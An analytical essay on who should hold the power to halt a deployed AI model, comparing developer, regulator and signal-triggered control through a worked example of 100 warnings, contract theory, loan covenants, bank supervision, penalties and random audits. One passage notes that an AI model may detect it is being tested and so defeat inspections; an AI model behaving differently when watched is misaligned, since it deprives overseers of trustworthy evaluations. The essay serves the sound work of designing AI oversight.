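People may be reluctant to hand over a decision even when, in theory, they should. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested this with a laboratory game based on Aghion and Tirole's model. One participant had the right to choose a project and could keep it or give it to a partner. Both could then pay for a better chance of learning what the projects were worth. Participants often kept the authority even when they would have earned more by giving it away, which suggests that people value being in charge for its own sake.

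Participants in control also put more effort into gathering information than was worthwhile, while many of those without control put in less, even though trying harder would have earned them more. If regulators and developers behave the same way, a regulator with halt authority will investigate more than its budget alone would suggest, which would partly offset its lack of information. A developer without that authority may investigate even less than Aghion and Tirole predict. Both are guesses, because the participants were playing for money in a laboratory and no official's career was at stake.

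People may keep control for reasons other than a taste for power. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports an experiment in which the worker already knew the facts, so the manager had no need to encourage research. The manager could choose one of three projects after hearing the worker's advice, or let the worker choose from either the full list or a shorter one. In three of four situations, the two wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favorite paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favorite paid the reverse, and a compromise paid each of them 80.

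Managers often kept the decision and relied on workers' advice. When they did delegate, they shortened the list more as a conflict became more likely, in line with the theory. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it mainly when they conflicted, so the advice was more useful than the main theoretical benchmarks implied. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think that a modest number of trusting managers may have given workers a reason to keep their messages meaningful.

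A regulator might therefore reasonably keep halt authority because it expects honest advice about most warnings, but the warnings that matter most are the ones on which its interests conflict with the developer's. In the example of the 100 warnings, the two sides agree about the 80 mildest and the 5 gravest when both can see q. They disagree about the 15 in between, and those are the ones the developer would misreport.

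Dessein and Holden (2021) analyze hierarchies whose members enjoy making decisions and find that people at the top are especially prone to keep too many decisions for themselves. That is a reason to settle in advance who may halt a model, instead of leaving a minister or a chief executive to decide during an emergency how much to delegate.

### The case for the developer, and the effect of competition

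The practical case for developer control rests on speed and knowledge. The developer can act as soon as its engineers understand a warning, without first explaining it to anyone. A regulator that depends on the developer's notice, as the Australian agency did after the Medicare break-in, cannot act until the notice arrives. Developers sometimes halt their own systems quickly, as Microsoft did with Tay.

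This case assumes that the developer's private costs stay close to those in the example, but competition can change them. Suppose a halt would also make the developer lose its lead over a rival, so that a false halt costs it 30 instead of 10. Much of that extra loss is a gain for the rival, so the cost to society can stay at 10. The developer's threshold is now 30/(30 + 19), or about 61 percent, and it keeps the model running even after the 5 most serious warnings. The average cost rises to 12.92, the same as if nobody could halt the model, and the uninformed regulator becomes the better choice.

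Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 suggests that competition affects such decisions. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

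The pledge concerned developing models rather than halting deployed ones, so it is only an indirect test. But halting a deployed model could easily cost more, because it has customers and revenue that a model in training does not. The change shows that a company can rewrite a voluntary promise to stop when stopping becomes expensive, but not that Anthropic would ignore a grave warning about a particular model.

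If a company pauses its model while its competitors carry on, it may lose customers to models that could be just as dangerous, in which case the public gains little. This is a reasonable objection to relying on one company's restraint, but it does not support leaving the decision with developers. If each company would stop only when the others did, someone needs the power to stop them all, which no single developer has.

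### The case for the regulator, and for damages

Supporters of regulator control point out that most of the harm from a missed halt falls on people who had no say in the decision. In the example, however, the regulator halts too often because it feels only 4 of the 10 units of harm caused by a false halt. One proposal tries to correct this by giving the regulator the power to halt models but letting companies sue it for damages if it does so needlessly.

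If damages made the regulator bear the full 10, its threshold would rise from 2 to 5 percent. It would still halt if it had only the average of 6.8 percent to go on. But it would now follow the developer's advice, even though damages give it no new information about the danger, because the warnings that the developer calls harmless average 4 percent, which is below the new threshold. The expected loss would fall from 9.32 to 7.42.

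The effect of damages depends largely on how a court measures the loss. A company would claim all the business it lost, including customers who moved to a competitor, which is more than society lost. If the regulator therefore counted each false halt as a loss of 50, its threshold would be 50/(50 + 190), or about 21 percent. Even with perfect information, it would then leave the model running after the 15 middling warnings, making the same mistakes as the developer. Damages might instead have too little effect, because the money would come from the public budget and not from the officials who ordered the halt.

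The court would also have to decide whether the halt was needless, although the danger would be no easier to verify after the halt than before. The halt may have removed the best evidence, since a halted model causes no incidents. Companies would find it easier to win a suit over procedure, such as one claiming that the regulator ignored a test it was legally required to consider. Such suits would discourage careless halts, but a careful regulator could still halt a model needlessly.

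The usual objection to regulator control is that officials may act politically, and better information does not prevent that. An official who wanted to punish a company could halt its model on any pretext. In the example, halting after all 100 warnings produces an average loss of 9.32, even if the official sees every q. An official protecting a favored company would never halt, which produces a loss of 12.92. Suits for damages might restrain the first official but not the second, because the people harmed by a missed halt would need their own claim.

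*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a central government regulator is a poor choice on practical and political grounds. It proposes that government authorize and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers who chose to join. Such a body could in principle also hold the authority to halt a model, and Dessein identifies cases in which a decision-maker does best to delegate to an intermediary. The private body would need to learn more than a government agency could and have less at stake in a halt than the developer.

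But Ball would reward certified developers with protection from liability when customers misuse their models. In the example, if that cut the developer's share of the harm from 19 to 5, its threshold would rise to 10/(10 + 5), or 67 percent, and it would keep the model running even after the most serious warnings. The certifying body's standards would then have to provide the caution that liability had provided. Ball would let several bodies compete for developers, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to attract members, but a body that depends on developers choosing to join has its own reason to hesitate before halting a member's model.

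## Letting the decision pass from one party to the other on a signal

In the example of the 100 warnings, the developer wrongly leaves the model running after the 15 middling warnings, and the uninformed regulator wrongly halts it after the 80 mild ones. It would be better to let the developer decide about the mild warnings and the regulator about the middling ones. A law can't divide authority this way directly, because no court can verify how dangerous a warning is. But a law or license can name a proxy, a verifiable fact that tends to accompany danger, and let the regulator halt the model when that fact appears. This is contingent control, which economists have studied mainly in contracts between companies and the people who finance them.

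### Entrepreneurs and investors

*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) explains the best-known model of contingent control, which Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published in 1992. An entrepreneur has a project but no money, so an investor pays for it. The project brings in cash, which the two can share, and gives the entrepreneur private benefits, such as personal satisfaction and a better reputation. Later, somebody has to decide whether to close the project. The investor considers only the cash, while the entrepreneur also considers the private benefits, so they may disagree.

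In *Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (Vauhkonen, 2003), an entrepreneur and an investor first sign a contract, and the investor pays. Both then learn the true state of the project, such as how good the idea is. Neither can prove this to a court, so the contract cannot say "close the project if the idea is bad". But a signal also appears that a court can verify and that tends to move with the true state, such as the company's short-term profit. The contract can therefore give the investor control if profit falls below a certain figure and leave it with the entrepreneur otherwise. After the signal, the two may renegotiate. Whoever has control then chooses what to do, and the returns come in.

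In Hart's numerical example, an entrepreneur receives a tenth of a project's cash and gets a private benefit worth $100 from carrying on. If closing the project would save $200, closing is better overall. The investor would close, but the entrepreneur would carry on, because closing would give the entrepreneur only $20 of the saving and lose the full $100. If closing would save only $80, carrying on is better overall, but the investor would still close, while the entrepreneur would carry on. The investor should therefore have control in the first situation and the entrepreneur in the second.

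As a simple extension, suppose that the two situations are equally likely and the parties do not bargain. The signal is then worth using only if it is right more than five times in six. If the entrepreneur always decides, the average waste is $50, because half the time a project that loses $100 on balance continues. If the investor always decides, it is $10. A signal that is right 90 percent of the time reduces the waste to $6. With one that is right only 80 percent of the time, the waste is $12, so the investor should keep control throughout.

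Goldstein, in *Financial Contracting*, a set of lecture slides from the Wharton School, classifies the cases by whose interests lead to the right decision:

- Entrepreneur control works best when the choice that gives the entrepreneur the most private benefit is also the best choice overall, whatever the state of the project.
- Investor control works best when the same is true of the choice that brings in the most cash.
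- Contingent control works best when neither is true. The entrepreneur might always want to expand and the investor never, although expansion is worthwhile only if the project is going well.

According to Vauhkonen, control also depends on how much money the entrepreneur needs. An entrepreneur who needs little can keep control, one who needs more must give it up after bad signals, and one who needs a great deal must give it up regardless of the signals. This is because an investor who cannot stop wasteful choices may never recover a large investment and so would refuse to make it.

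Later work has qualified these results. A comment on the original paper, also titled *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that the paper's main result holds only under an additional condition. Vauhkonen finds that investor control is best in a wider range of cases than Aghion and Bolton thought. Yerramilli (2011) finds that the best arrangement must be either permanent investor control or control that the manager keeps only after good performance.

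### How a regulator differs from an investor

In the Aghion–Bolton model, the entrepreneur and the investor share all the gains and losses, so an agreement that suits both harms nobody else. A deployed AI model, however, can harm people outside the agreement. A regulator is supposed to represent them, but it does not lose its own money when it makes a mistake. The developer and the regulator might therefore both be content with an arrangement that leaves the public worse off.

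The investor in the model also knows more than a regulator usually does. Both parties in the model see the true state of the project, so an investor who takes control can decide based on the facts. A regulator that takes over after a trigger fires may know little except that it fired. In that case, the quality of its decision depends almost entirely on the quality of the proxy.

The entrepreneur accepts the arrangement because nobody would fund the project otherwise. A developer does not need the regulator's money, so the law has to give it another reason to accept, for example by making the trigger a condition of deployment. An investor may accept a payment to let a project continue, but a regulator cannot properly sell permission to run a dangerous model. It can accept safeguards instead, such as a filter or closer monitoring, but their value is harder to judge than that of cash.

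Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that he and Aghion first explained the conflict between entrepreneur and investor as a sincere difference of opinion, with the entrepreneur more optimistic about risky projects. They switched to private benefits after almost everyone advised them to. Their first explanation makes the analogy closer than the published model suggests. A developer, too, may keep a model running because it honestly thinks the warning is harmless. Under contingent control, nobody has to find out whether the developer is acting from optimism or self-interest.

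Bolton considers the model's notion of private benefits somewhat vague and its restrictions on what a court can enforce somewhat arbitrary. He also says the theory has offered practitioners little operational guidance. It explains why control might move after a bad signal, but a legislator would still have to work out whether a particular signal was good enough.

### A trigger for the hundred warnings

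The warnings example can show how good a signal must be to justify moving the power to halt the model from the developer to the regulator. Suppose the signal is a verifiable fact that appears after 10 percent of the mild warnings, 70 percent of the middling ones and 90 percent of the most serious. If it appears, the regulator takes over and halts the model. Otherwise the developer decides, and halts the model only after the most serious warnings.

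On average, the trigger fires after 8 of the 80 mild warnings. These unnecessary halts have an expected loss of 9.9 each, and the other 72 warnings, after which the model keeps running, have an expected loss of 1.9 each, for a total of 216. Of the 15 middling warnings, an average of 10.5 lead to a halt, with an expected loss of 8 each, and 4.5 do not, with an expected loss of 38 each, for a total of 255. The model stops after all 5 of the most serious warnings, because the developer halts it even when the trigger does not fire, and these warnings add 20 to the expected loss. The total is 491, or 4.91 per warning, compared with 7.42 when the developer decides alone and 9.32 when the uninformed regulator does.

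| Arrangement | Halts per 100 warnings | Average cost per warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule | 20 | 2.92 |
| Trigger firing after 10%, 70% and 90% | 23.5 | 4.91 |
| Same trigger, with the developer halving each rate | 14.25 | 6.17 |
| Developer always decides | 5 | 7.42 |
| Trigger firing 60% of the time whatever the danger | 62 | 8.56 |
| Uninformed regulator always decides | 100 | 9.32 |

A proxy that fires 60 percent of the time regardless of the danger carries no information. It assigns each warning at random to the regulator or the developer, so the result, 8.56, lies between their two averages and is worse than leaving every decision to the developer. A legislature that adopted such a trigger because it was easy to prove in court would do harm.

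Compared with developer control, each extra halt after a mild warning makes the outcome worse by 8, and each extra halt after a middling one makes it better by 30. Let a be the share of mild warnings after which the trigger fires and b the share of middling ones. With 80 mild and 15 middling warnings, the trigger helps only if 450b is greater than 640a, so it must fire more than 1.42 times as often after middling warnings as after mild ones. The proxy in the example fires 7 times as often, well above this threshold.

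That margin depends on how rare real danger is. If there were 800 mild warnings instead of 80 and nothing else changed, the trigger would have to fire more than 14 times as often after the middling ones. The same proxy would then do worse than leaving the developer in charge. A proxy that works well for a model with a troubled record might therefore cause too many needless halts if the law applied it to every model in use.

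The developer would halt after the most serious warnings anyway, so the proxy only needs to separate moderate danger from very little. Detecting the most serious warnings does matter if competition makes the developer unwilling to halt even then. The average loss under developer control is then 12.92, as the previous section showed. With the trigger, the average loss rises only to 5.46, because the trigger misses one in ten of the most serious warnings. Contingent control is therefore much less sensitive than developer control to a mistake about the developer's incentives.

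The arrangement must bind the regulator too. When the trigger does not fire, the average chance of danger falls from 6.8 percent to about 2.5 percent. That is below the 5 percent at which society should halt the model, but above the regulator's own threshold of about 2 percent. A regulator that kept full authority and treated the proxy as one more piece of evidence would therefore halt after all 100 warnings, and the loss would be 9.32, as before. For the trigger to help, the law must deny the regulator the power to halt when the trigger has not fired.

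A trigger can also have more than two outcomes. Vauhkonen adds an intermediate signal, after which the entrepreneur and the investor must agree on what to do. If they cannot, each has an equal chance of getting control. He suggests that a board could produce the same result if each side had equal votes and a neutral member broke ties. For a deployed model, an intermediate result might require the developer and the regulator to agree on a restriction, with an independent expert deciding if they could not. The expert would need to understand the evidence, or the decision would be little better than the coin toss in Vauhkonen's model.

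### Noise, manipulation and disclosure

Developers can influence many proxies, for instance by delaying incident reports. Suppose the developer in the example halves all three firing rates. The trigger still fires 7 times as often after middling warnings as after mild ones, so it remains better than developer control. But it delivers only half the benefit, and the average loss rises from 4.91 to 6.17.

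Selective manipulation does more damage than halving all the rates. If the developer could suppress the trigger only after middling warnings, cutting its rate there from 70 to 10 percent, the average loss would be 7.61, slightly worse than with no trigger. Halving all the rates also prevents some halts after mild warnings, but those halts were mistakes.

The developer's own losses give it more reason to prevent false alarms than justified halts. By its own estimate, halting after a mild warning leaves it 9.7 worse off than carrying on, because it gives up 9.9 to avoid an expected loss of only 0.2. After a middling warning, the difference is 4.2. If suppressing the trigger took effort each time, the developer would start with the mild warnings, where suppression would benefit society. A process for contesting a trigger could use this motive, provided someone could tell a justified objection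 from an excuse.

*A Theory of Covenant Accounting Adjustment* (Gao, Jiang and Lu, 2026) reaches a related result for loan agreements. A covenant is a promise in such an agreement, for instance to keep the company's net worth above a stated figure, and the lender gains control rights if the borrower breaks it. In the paper, the borrowing company's manager can look for flaws in the accounting rule before signing. Some flaws cause false alarms, making a healthy company look weak, while others cause "undue optimism", making a weak company look healthy. The manager always reports flaws that cause false alarms but reports those that cause undue optimism only if they are small.

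Correcting an optimistic flaw makes the manager lose control more often. In return, the lender accepts a lower interest rate, and the two avoid some costly renegotiation. These gains make it worthwhile for the manager to disclose a small flaw, but when the flaw is large, the manager does better by letting the lender overestimate its chance of getting control. If the lender has all the bargaining power, it is instead the lender who conceals large flaws, in this case ones that cause false alarms.

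A developer that helped write a trigger would probably behave like the manager. It would readily point out harmless behavior that the proposed wording would catch, but would be slower to mention dangerous behavior that the wording would miss. It may have even less reason than the manager to disclose such a gap, because a licensed developer would not get a lower interest rate in return. Gao and colleagues also assume that the lender can check a proposed correction at no cost, which a regulator often cannot do. The regulator therefore needs to search for missed dangers itself, but it can leave much of the search for false alarms to the developer.

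### Bargaining after the trigger fires

Once the trigger has fired, the parties may agree on something other than a halt. In Hart's example, suppose the entrepreneur has control and wants to continue a project that would be better closed. The investor could pay the entrepreneur to close it, and any payment between $80 and $180 would leave both better off. If instead the investor has control and wants to close a project worth continuing, the entrepreneur would have to pay between $72 and $92 to keep it open, but has no money. Whether bargaining corrects a mistake therefore depends on who has control and what each side can offer.

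A developer can offer new safeguards, which may be better than a halt if the trigger was a false alarm. Suppose in the warnings example a safeguard costs 4 and removes 90 percent of the expected harm, and the regulator accepts it whenever it is offered. The developer offers it after the mild and middling warnings but prefers to halt after the most serious ones. The average cost falls from 4.91 to 4.43, almost entirely because the safeguard replaces a needless halt in the 8 false alarms.

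If the safeguard removes only half the expected harm, the average loss rises to 6.09. Replacing the halt with the safeguard is still an improvement after mild warnings, but after a middling one the expected loss is 23 instead of 8. The developer would offer the weaker safeguard anyway, because it bears only a tenth of the remaining harm. The regulator would therefore need to test the safeguard before accepting it, but may be no better at judging safeguards than at judging the original danger.

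The prospect of a settlement also gives the developer less reason to avoid setting off the trigger. When halts are certain, the developer loses an average of 1.22 per warning because of the trigger, and would give up as much to avoid it. If the developer can always settle by adopting the effective safeguard, the figure is only 0.37. A developer that expects to settle may do less beforehand to make the model safe, although it also has less reason to manipulate the proxy.

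Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole analyzed this problem for companies in 1994. In their model, which Goldstein presents, a manager makes an effort only if poor results will lead outsiders to take harsh action, even though that action is no longer efficient by the time they take it. No contract can specify the action, but the company can arrange for control to go to lenders, who will want to take it because they gain little if a risky project succeeds and so prefer safe choices. A regulator more inclined to halt a model than society would like could be useful for the same reason, as long as it has control only after a bad signal.

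Another way to make the threat credible is to make settlements harder to reach. Bolton describes work with David Scharfstein showing that a company is less tempted to stop paying its debts for strategic reasons if it owes money to several creditors, because it would have to bargain with all of them. But this also makes it harder for a company that cannot pay to get the quick settlement it needs. Similarly, requiring a second agency to approve any agreement to lift a halt would discourage developers from counting on an easy settlement, but it would also prolong halts prompted by false alarms.

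The outcome also depends on what happens if the talks fail. *Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) shows that a contract can typically secure efficient investment by fixing what happens when later bargaining breaks down and giving one side all the bargaining power. A developer has reason to make a good offer quickly if its AI model stays halted during talks, but if the model stays in use, the developer gains from delay while the public bears the risk.

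### What loan covenants show

Loan covenants are common, and they provide the best evidence on what happens when control passes on a verifiable signal. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) examined the official filings of all US nonfinancial companies from 1996 through 2008. Between 10 and 20 percent of the companies reported breaking a financial covenant in any given year.

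Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, measured how breaking a covenant affects a company's investment. Companies that break covenants may be in trouble anyway, so simply comparing them with other companies would be misleading. Chava and Roberts instead compared companies just below the covenant's cutoff with companies just above it. If a covenant requires net worth of $1 billion, a company with $0.95 billion differs little from one with $1.05 billion, except that its lender has gained the right to demand early repayment.

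The data covered loans that began between 1994 and 2005. They included 13,021 quarterly observations on 1,100 companies with covenants on net worth, and 5,428 on 499 companies with covenants on the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts). After a violation, investment fell by about 1 percent of the company's capital per quarter, a drop of 13 percent from its earlier level. The result was nearly the same when the sample included only companies close to the cutoff.

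Investment fell most where lenders had most reason to worry about the managers. It fell by 1.7 percent of capital at companies that had not dealt with their lender before, but by 0.2 percent at those borrowing from a long-standing one. It fell by 2.3 percent at companies with a single lender and by 0.3 percent at those borrowing from a large group. Chava and Roberts interpret the second difference as a sign that large groups of lenders restrain managers' misconduct in the first place. That interpretation fits the argument about making settlements hard to reach.

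Covenant violations rarely lead to default or a demand for early repayment. Lenders instead use the threat to obtain changes. Nini and colleagues found that violations coincided with new agreements that restricted companies' decisions more tightly. Companies cut acquisitions, capital spending and payments to shareholders, and more of them replaced their chief executives. Their operating results and share prices later improved, and Nini and colleagues conclude that creditors' actions raised the value of the average company that broke a covenant. Renegotiation is routine even without a violation. Bolton cites a finding by Roberts and Sufi that borrowers and lenders renegotiate over 90 percent of long-term corporate debt before it falls due.

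This evidence supports a sensitive trigger that usually leads to a negotiated restriction, with a full shutdown held in reserve. But lenders have advantages that a regulator of AI models would lack. They lose money if they let a dangerous situation continue and may lose a customer if they overreact, so they bear a good share of the losses from both kinds of error. They can also read a company's accounts far more easily than an official can interpret a model's behavior. The improvement in company value also does not measure effects on people outside the company.

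Chava and Roberts chose to study covenants on net worth and the current ratio partly because those terms have standardized, unambiguous definitions. They avoided covenants based on debt because, depending on the loan, "debt" can mean long-term debt, total debt, secured debt or something else. Measures of AI capability are much less settled than net worth or the current ratio. METR's time-horizon figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on the scoring rule that a cutoff based on it could not identify borderline cases the way a net-worth covenant does.

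### Venture capital contracts

Venture capital contracts resemble the Aghion–Bolton model more closely, because a few investors deal directly with a company's founders. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, examines 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture capital partnerships. The contracts often made control depend on performance. Hart reports that investors might gain board control if earnings or net worth fell below a stated level, while founders might gain a larger share of the returns if a regulator approved their product or they obtained a patent.

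Control also shifted gradually. Investors took full control if a company did badly, founders gained more rights as it improved, and investors gave up most of their control if it did very well. In the working-paper version, Kaplan and Strömberg (2000) judged the contracts most consistent with the theories of Aghion and Bolton and of Dewatripont and Tirole.

The study shows that experienced investors choose to write such contracts, which suggests they find them useful, but it does not measure whether companies do better as a result. It also concerns parties who chose each other and could have refused the terms. The most useful feature for AI models may be that founders regain control when things go well. A law that gave the regulator the power to halt a model after a bad signal could similarly return that power to the developer once it had met stated conditions. Without such a provision, one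 false alarm would give the regulator that power permanently.

Hart points out that the theory alone does not require control to pass to investors after bad results. A very successful company might need to replace its founder with a professional manager, and investors should then take control after good results. He suggests that contracts avoid this because founders would have little reason to work hard if they lost their jobs by succeeding, and might even waste money to make the accounts look worse. The equivalent mistake for AI models would be a trigger that shifts control whenever a developer finds and reports a problem.

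### When a bank's capital runs low

Bank supervision is a closer parallel in one respect, because many of the people at risk are outsiders who can do little to protect themselves. In a book on banking, also from 1994, Dewatripont and Tirole argue that a supervisor should act on behalf of depositors, who are too numerous and too small to monitor a bank. Shareholders keep control while the bank has enough capital, the cushion that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. When capital falls too low, control passes to the supervisor.

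US banking law has worked in roughly this way since 1991, under rules known as prompt corrective action. Supervisors place banks in five categories, mainly according to their capital ratios, and must impose tighter restrictions as a bank moves down. A bank in the lowest category normally faces closure within 90 days. Congress made much of this mandatory because supervisors had been too willing to give failing banks more time during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The rules therefore address the risk, missing from the warnings example, that a regulator may hesitate to act even when it has the authority and the facts.

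The triggers have often fired late, however, because reported capital falls only after a bank recognizes losses in its accounts. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it still counted as well capitalized because its regulatory capital did not reflect large losses on bonds it had not sold. Supervisors could have verified the capital figure in court, but it was a poor guide to whether the bank was about to fail.

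A late trigger can be nearly as harmful as an inaccurate one. Suppose that in the warnings example the trigger keeps its original accuracy but fires only after half of any harm has happened. A halt after a middling warning then saves 11 instead of 30, and the average loss is 6.98, not much better than the developer's 7.42. A trigger based on reported incidents could easily be this late, as the Medicare delay suggests. A reported bypass or an alert from a monitoring tool may come before any harm, but such early signals are also more likely to be false alarms, so a faster trigger will usually be less accurate.

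## Getting the developer to reveal what it knows

In the example of the 100 warnings, a regulator that can see q, the chance that the model is dangerous, reduces the average loss to 2.92. None of the triggers does as well, so it may be worth putting less effort into better proxies and more into learning what the developer knows. There are two problems. Often only the developer has the signal, as when only OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in. At other times the developer and the regulator both know how serious a warning is, but neither could prove it to a court. Penalties and inspections can bring out hidden evidence, but they do little to solve the second problem.

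### Reporting duties and penalties

A law can require developers to report warnings and punish concealment. In the example, this duty matters only after the 15 middling warnings, where q is 20 percent. After a mild warning, the regulator lets the model run even if the developer reports honestly, and after one of the most serious warnings, the developer wants to halt the model anyway. If the developer reports a middling warning honestly, the regulator halts the model, and the developer's expected loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it conceals the warning and keeps the model running, its expected loss is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8, which is 4.2 lower.

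Suppose that concealment comes to light only if harm follows, and that investigators can then prove it half the time. Harm follows with a probability of 20 percent, so the developer has a 10 percent chance of paying the penalty. To outweigh the gain, the penalty must be at least 4.2/0.1, or 42. More generally, if s is the chance of proof once harm has happened, the smallest penalty that works is

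P = (10(1 − q) − 19q)/(qs).

Milder warnings need larger penalties, because the developer gains more by concealing them and harm is less likely to expose the concealment. At q = 10 percent, twice the level at which society should halt the model, the penalty P has to be 142. Competition also raises the required penalty. If a needless halt would cost the developer 30 because a rival would catch up, the penalty for concealing a 20 percent warning has to be 202.

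The penalty can fail to deter concealment if detection is weak or the developer's assets are limited. If investigators can prove concealment only one time in ten, the penalty needed rises from 42 to 210. If the developer can pay no more than 30 in total and owes 19 in damages after the harm, only 11 is left for the penalty. A 10 percent chance of losing 11 costs it 1.1 on average, so concealment is still profitable. Lawmakers could require developers to deposit money in advance or make executives personally liable.

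Reducing what the developer loses by being honest also helps. Suppose the regulator responded to honest reports with a narrower restriction that prevented the harm just as well, but made the developer lose only 4.75 instead of 10 when the restriction was unnecessary. The developer would then gain nothing by concealing a middling warning.

A court must also be able to tell whether the developer broke the disclosure rule. It cannot verify that engineers privately put the danger at 20 percent, so the rule has to specify particular records, such as test results or monitoring alerts, and set a deadline for handing them over. A developer could still comply by hiding the important record among thousands of others, or by never running the test. The rule therefore needs minimum standards for testing and record-keeping.

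Even a large penalty may not make a developer fully honest. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, analyzes a company that tells an auditor what mix of situations its AI system will face, so that the auditor can test it on that mix. The company benefits from declaring an easier mix than the real one. In the model, the gain from a small misstatement grows in proportion to its size, while the penalty grows with the square of its size. Some small misstatement therefore leaves the company better off at any finite penalty. A heavier penalty makes that misstatement smaller, so the regulator can limit how much danger a company hides but cannot get complete honesty through penalties alone.

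### Inspections and whistleblowers

A regulator that doesn't want to wait for harm can pay to find out the facts. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Robert Townsend (1979) studied a lender who cannot see how well a borrower's project has done but can pay to check. Checking every time wastes money, but if the lender never checks, the borrower can falsely claim that the project failed. Under his assumptions, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum. The lender pays for an investigation only if the borrower fails to pay that sum, and then takes whatever the project earned.

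The lender checks only the claim that would benefit the borrower. The regulator should likewise inspect only claims that a warning is harmless. A developer that admits to a middling warning is speaking against its own interest, so the regulator can halt the model without an inspection. Suppose each inspection costs c and always reveals q. If the regulator inspects every claim that a warning is harmless, the developer gains nothing by lying and makes the claim only after the 80 mild warnings. The total loss is then 292 + 80c, which is less than the 742 under developer control if c is below about 5.6.

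Random inspections cost much less. If a false claim carries a penalty of 42, inspecting one claim in ten is enough to deter false claims. The regulator then makes about 8 inspections instead of 80, and the arrangement is worthwhile even if each inspection costs as much as 56. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* that audits should typically be random for this reason.

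These figures assume that inspections are accurate, but they may not be if the model detects that it is being tested. To prevent this, deVadoss proposes that the auditor examine a random sample of the system's ordinary work. Before the work begins, the auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that fixes the choice of tasks without disclosing it. Neither the model nor the company can tell which tasks the auditor will examine, and the auditor cannot change the selection after seeing the results.

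deVadoss's proposal works only if someone independent can judge afterwards whether the model acted properly, because a company that controlled those judgments could corrupt the audit. deVadoss tested the proposal only on synthetic data. A random sample could also easily miss a dangerous action that a model takes once in a million tasks.

Employees can reveal what inspectors miss. In the penalty calculation, if witnesses from inside the company raised the chance of proof from one half to nine tenths, the necessary penalty would fall from 42 to about 23. But employees are unlikely to come forward if they expect to lose their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, two of them believed they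 were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, a law that protects whistleblowers should state what employees may tell an evaluator.

### When both sides know and neither can prove it

If the regulator knows how serious a warning is and can be trusted, the law can let it decide without asking a court to judge the danger. The problem is harder when the regulator might halt a harmless model for political reasons and the developer might deny a real danger.

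*Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) shows how a sequence of moves can reveal a fact that two parties know but no court can check. The method relies on a choice that a person would make differently depending on the truth. For a halt, the choice could be whether to pay to keep the model running. Avoiding a halt is worth 9.7 to the developer after a mild warning but only 4.2 after a middling one, so at a price of 7 it would pay after the mild warning but not the middling one.

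The procedure could run as follows:

1. **Claim.** The developer declares the warning mild or middling. If it declares it middling, the model halts and the procedure ends.
2. **Challenge.** If the developer declares the warning mild, the regulator may accept this, in which case the model keeps running, or challenge it.
3. **Payment.** A challenged developer pays a fine of 5 to the treasury. It then either halts the model or pays another 7 to keep it running. If it halts, the challenge has succeeded. If it pays the 7, the challenge has failed and the regulator pays a fine.

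| What both parties know | Developer's loss if it halts | Developer's loss if it pays 7 and keeps running | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| q is 1 percent | 9.9 | 7.2 | Keep running |
| q is 20 percent | 8 | 10.8 | Halt |

The table leaves out the fine of 5, which the developer owes either way. A refund for keeping the model running would distort the choice.

After a middling warning, the regulator can safely challenge a false claim, because the developer will then halt the model. A lie costs the developer 13 instead of 8, so it admits the danger at the start. After a mild warning, the regulator expects a challenge to fail, so it doesn't make one. In theory, nobody ever pays, and a court would only have to verify who said what and who paid.

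The theory requires each side to be certain of what the other knows, but doubts about whether an AI model is dangerous are substantial. Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012) that even tiny doubts can undo the result. Suppose the regulator reads the evidence as middling but knows there is a very small chance that this reading is wrong. If developers always told the truth, a developer's claim that the warning was mild would suggest that the regulator had misread the evidence. The regulator might then hold back for fear of the fine. A developer that foresees this has reason to lie, so honesty is no longer guaranteed.

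Laboratory results are also discouraging. Aghion, Ernst Fehr and colleagues (2018) had buyers and sellers trade goods under a Moore–Repullo procedure and found that a substantial number of buyers lied even when both sides knew the goods' value. Many expected to gain by lying because they doubted that their partners would respond rationally. Lying became more common and more persistent when the experimenters added a little uncertainty about the value. Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that people who had lied often retaliated against a justified challenge, even at a cost to themselves. When they redesigned the procedure to allow for this, people were much more honest.

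In the halt procedure, a developer caught in a lie could retaliate by paying the 7. This would leave it only 2.8 worse off than halting, but the regulator would pay a fine and a dangerous model would stay in use. A developer that wrongly believed its model was safe would make the same choice. The procedure reveals what the developer believes, which may be false. These are good reasons not to rely on the procedure for shutdowns.

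### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An independent checker could help with both problems. It can examine evidence that the developer keeps private, and its conclusion can serve as the trigger because a court can verify what the checker concluded even when it cannot judge the danger itself. Governments could license such checkers, as a California proposal would. The sealed sample that deVadoss suggests for auditing companies could also be used to grade the checkers, by comparing the failure rate they certified with the rate seen in use.

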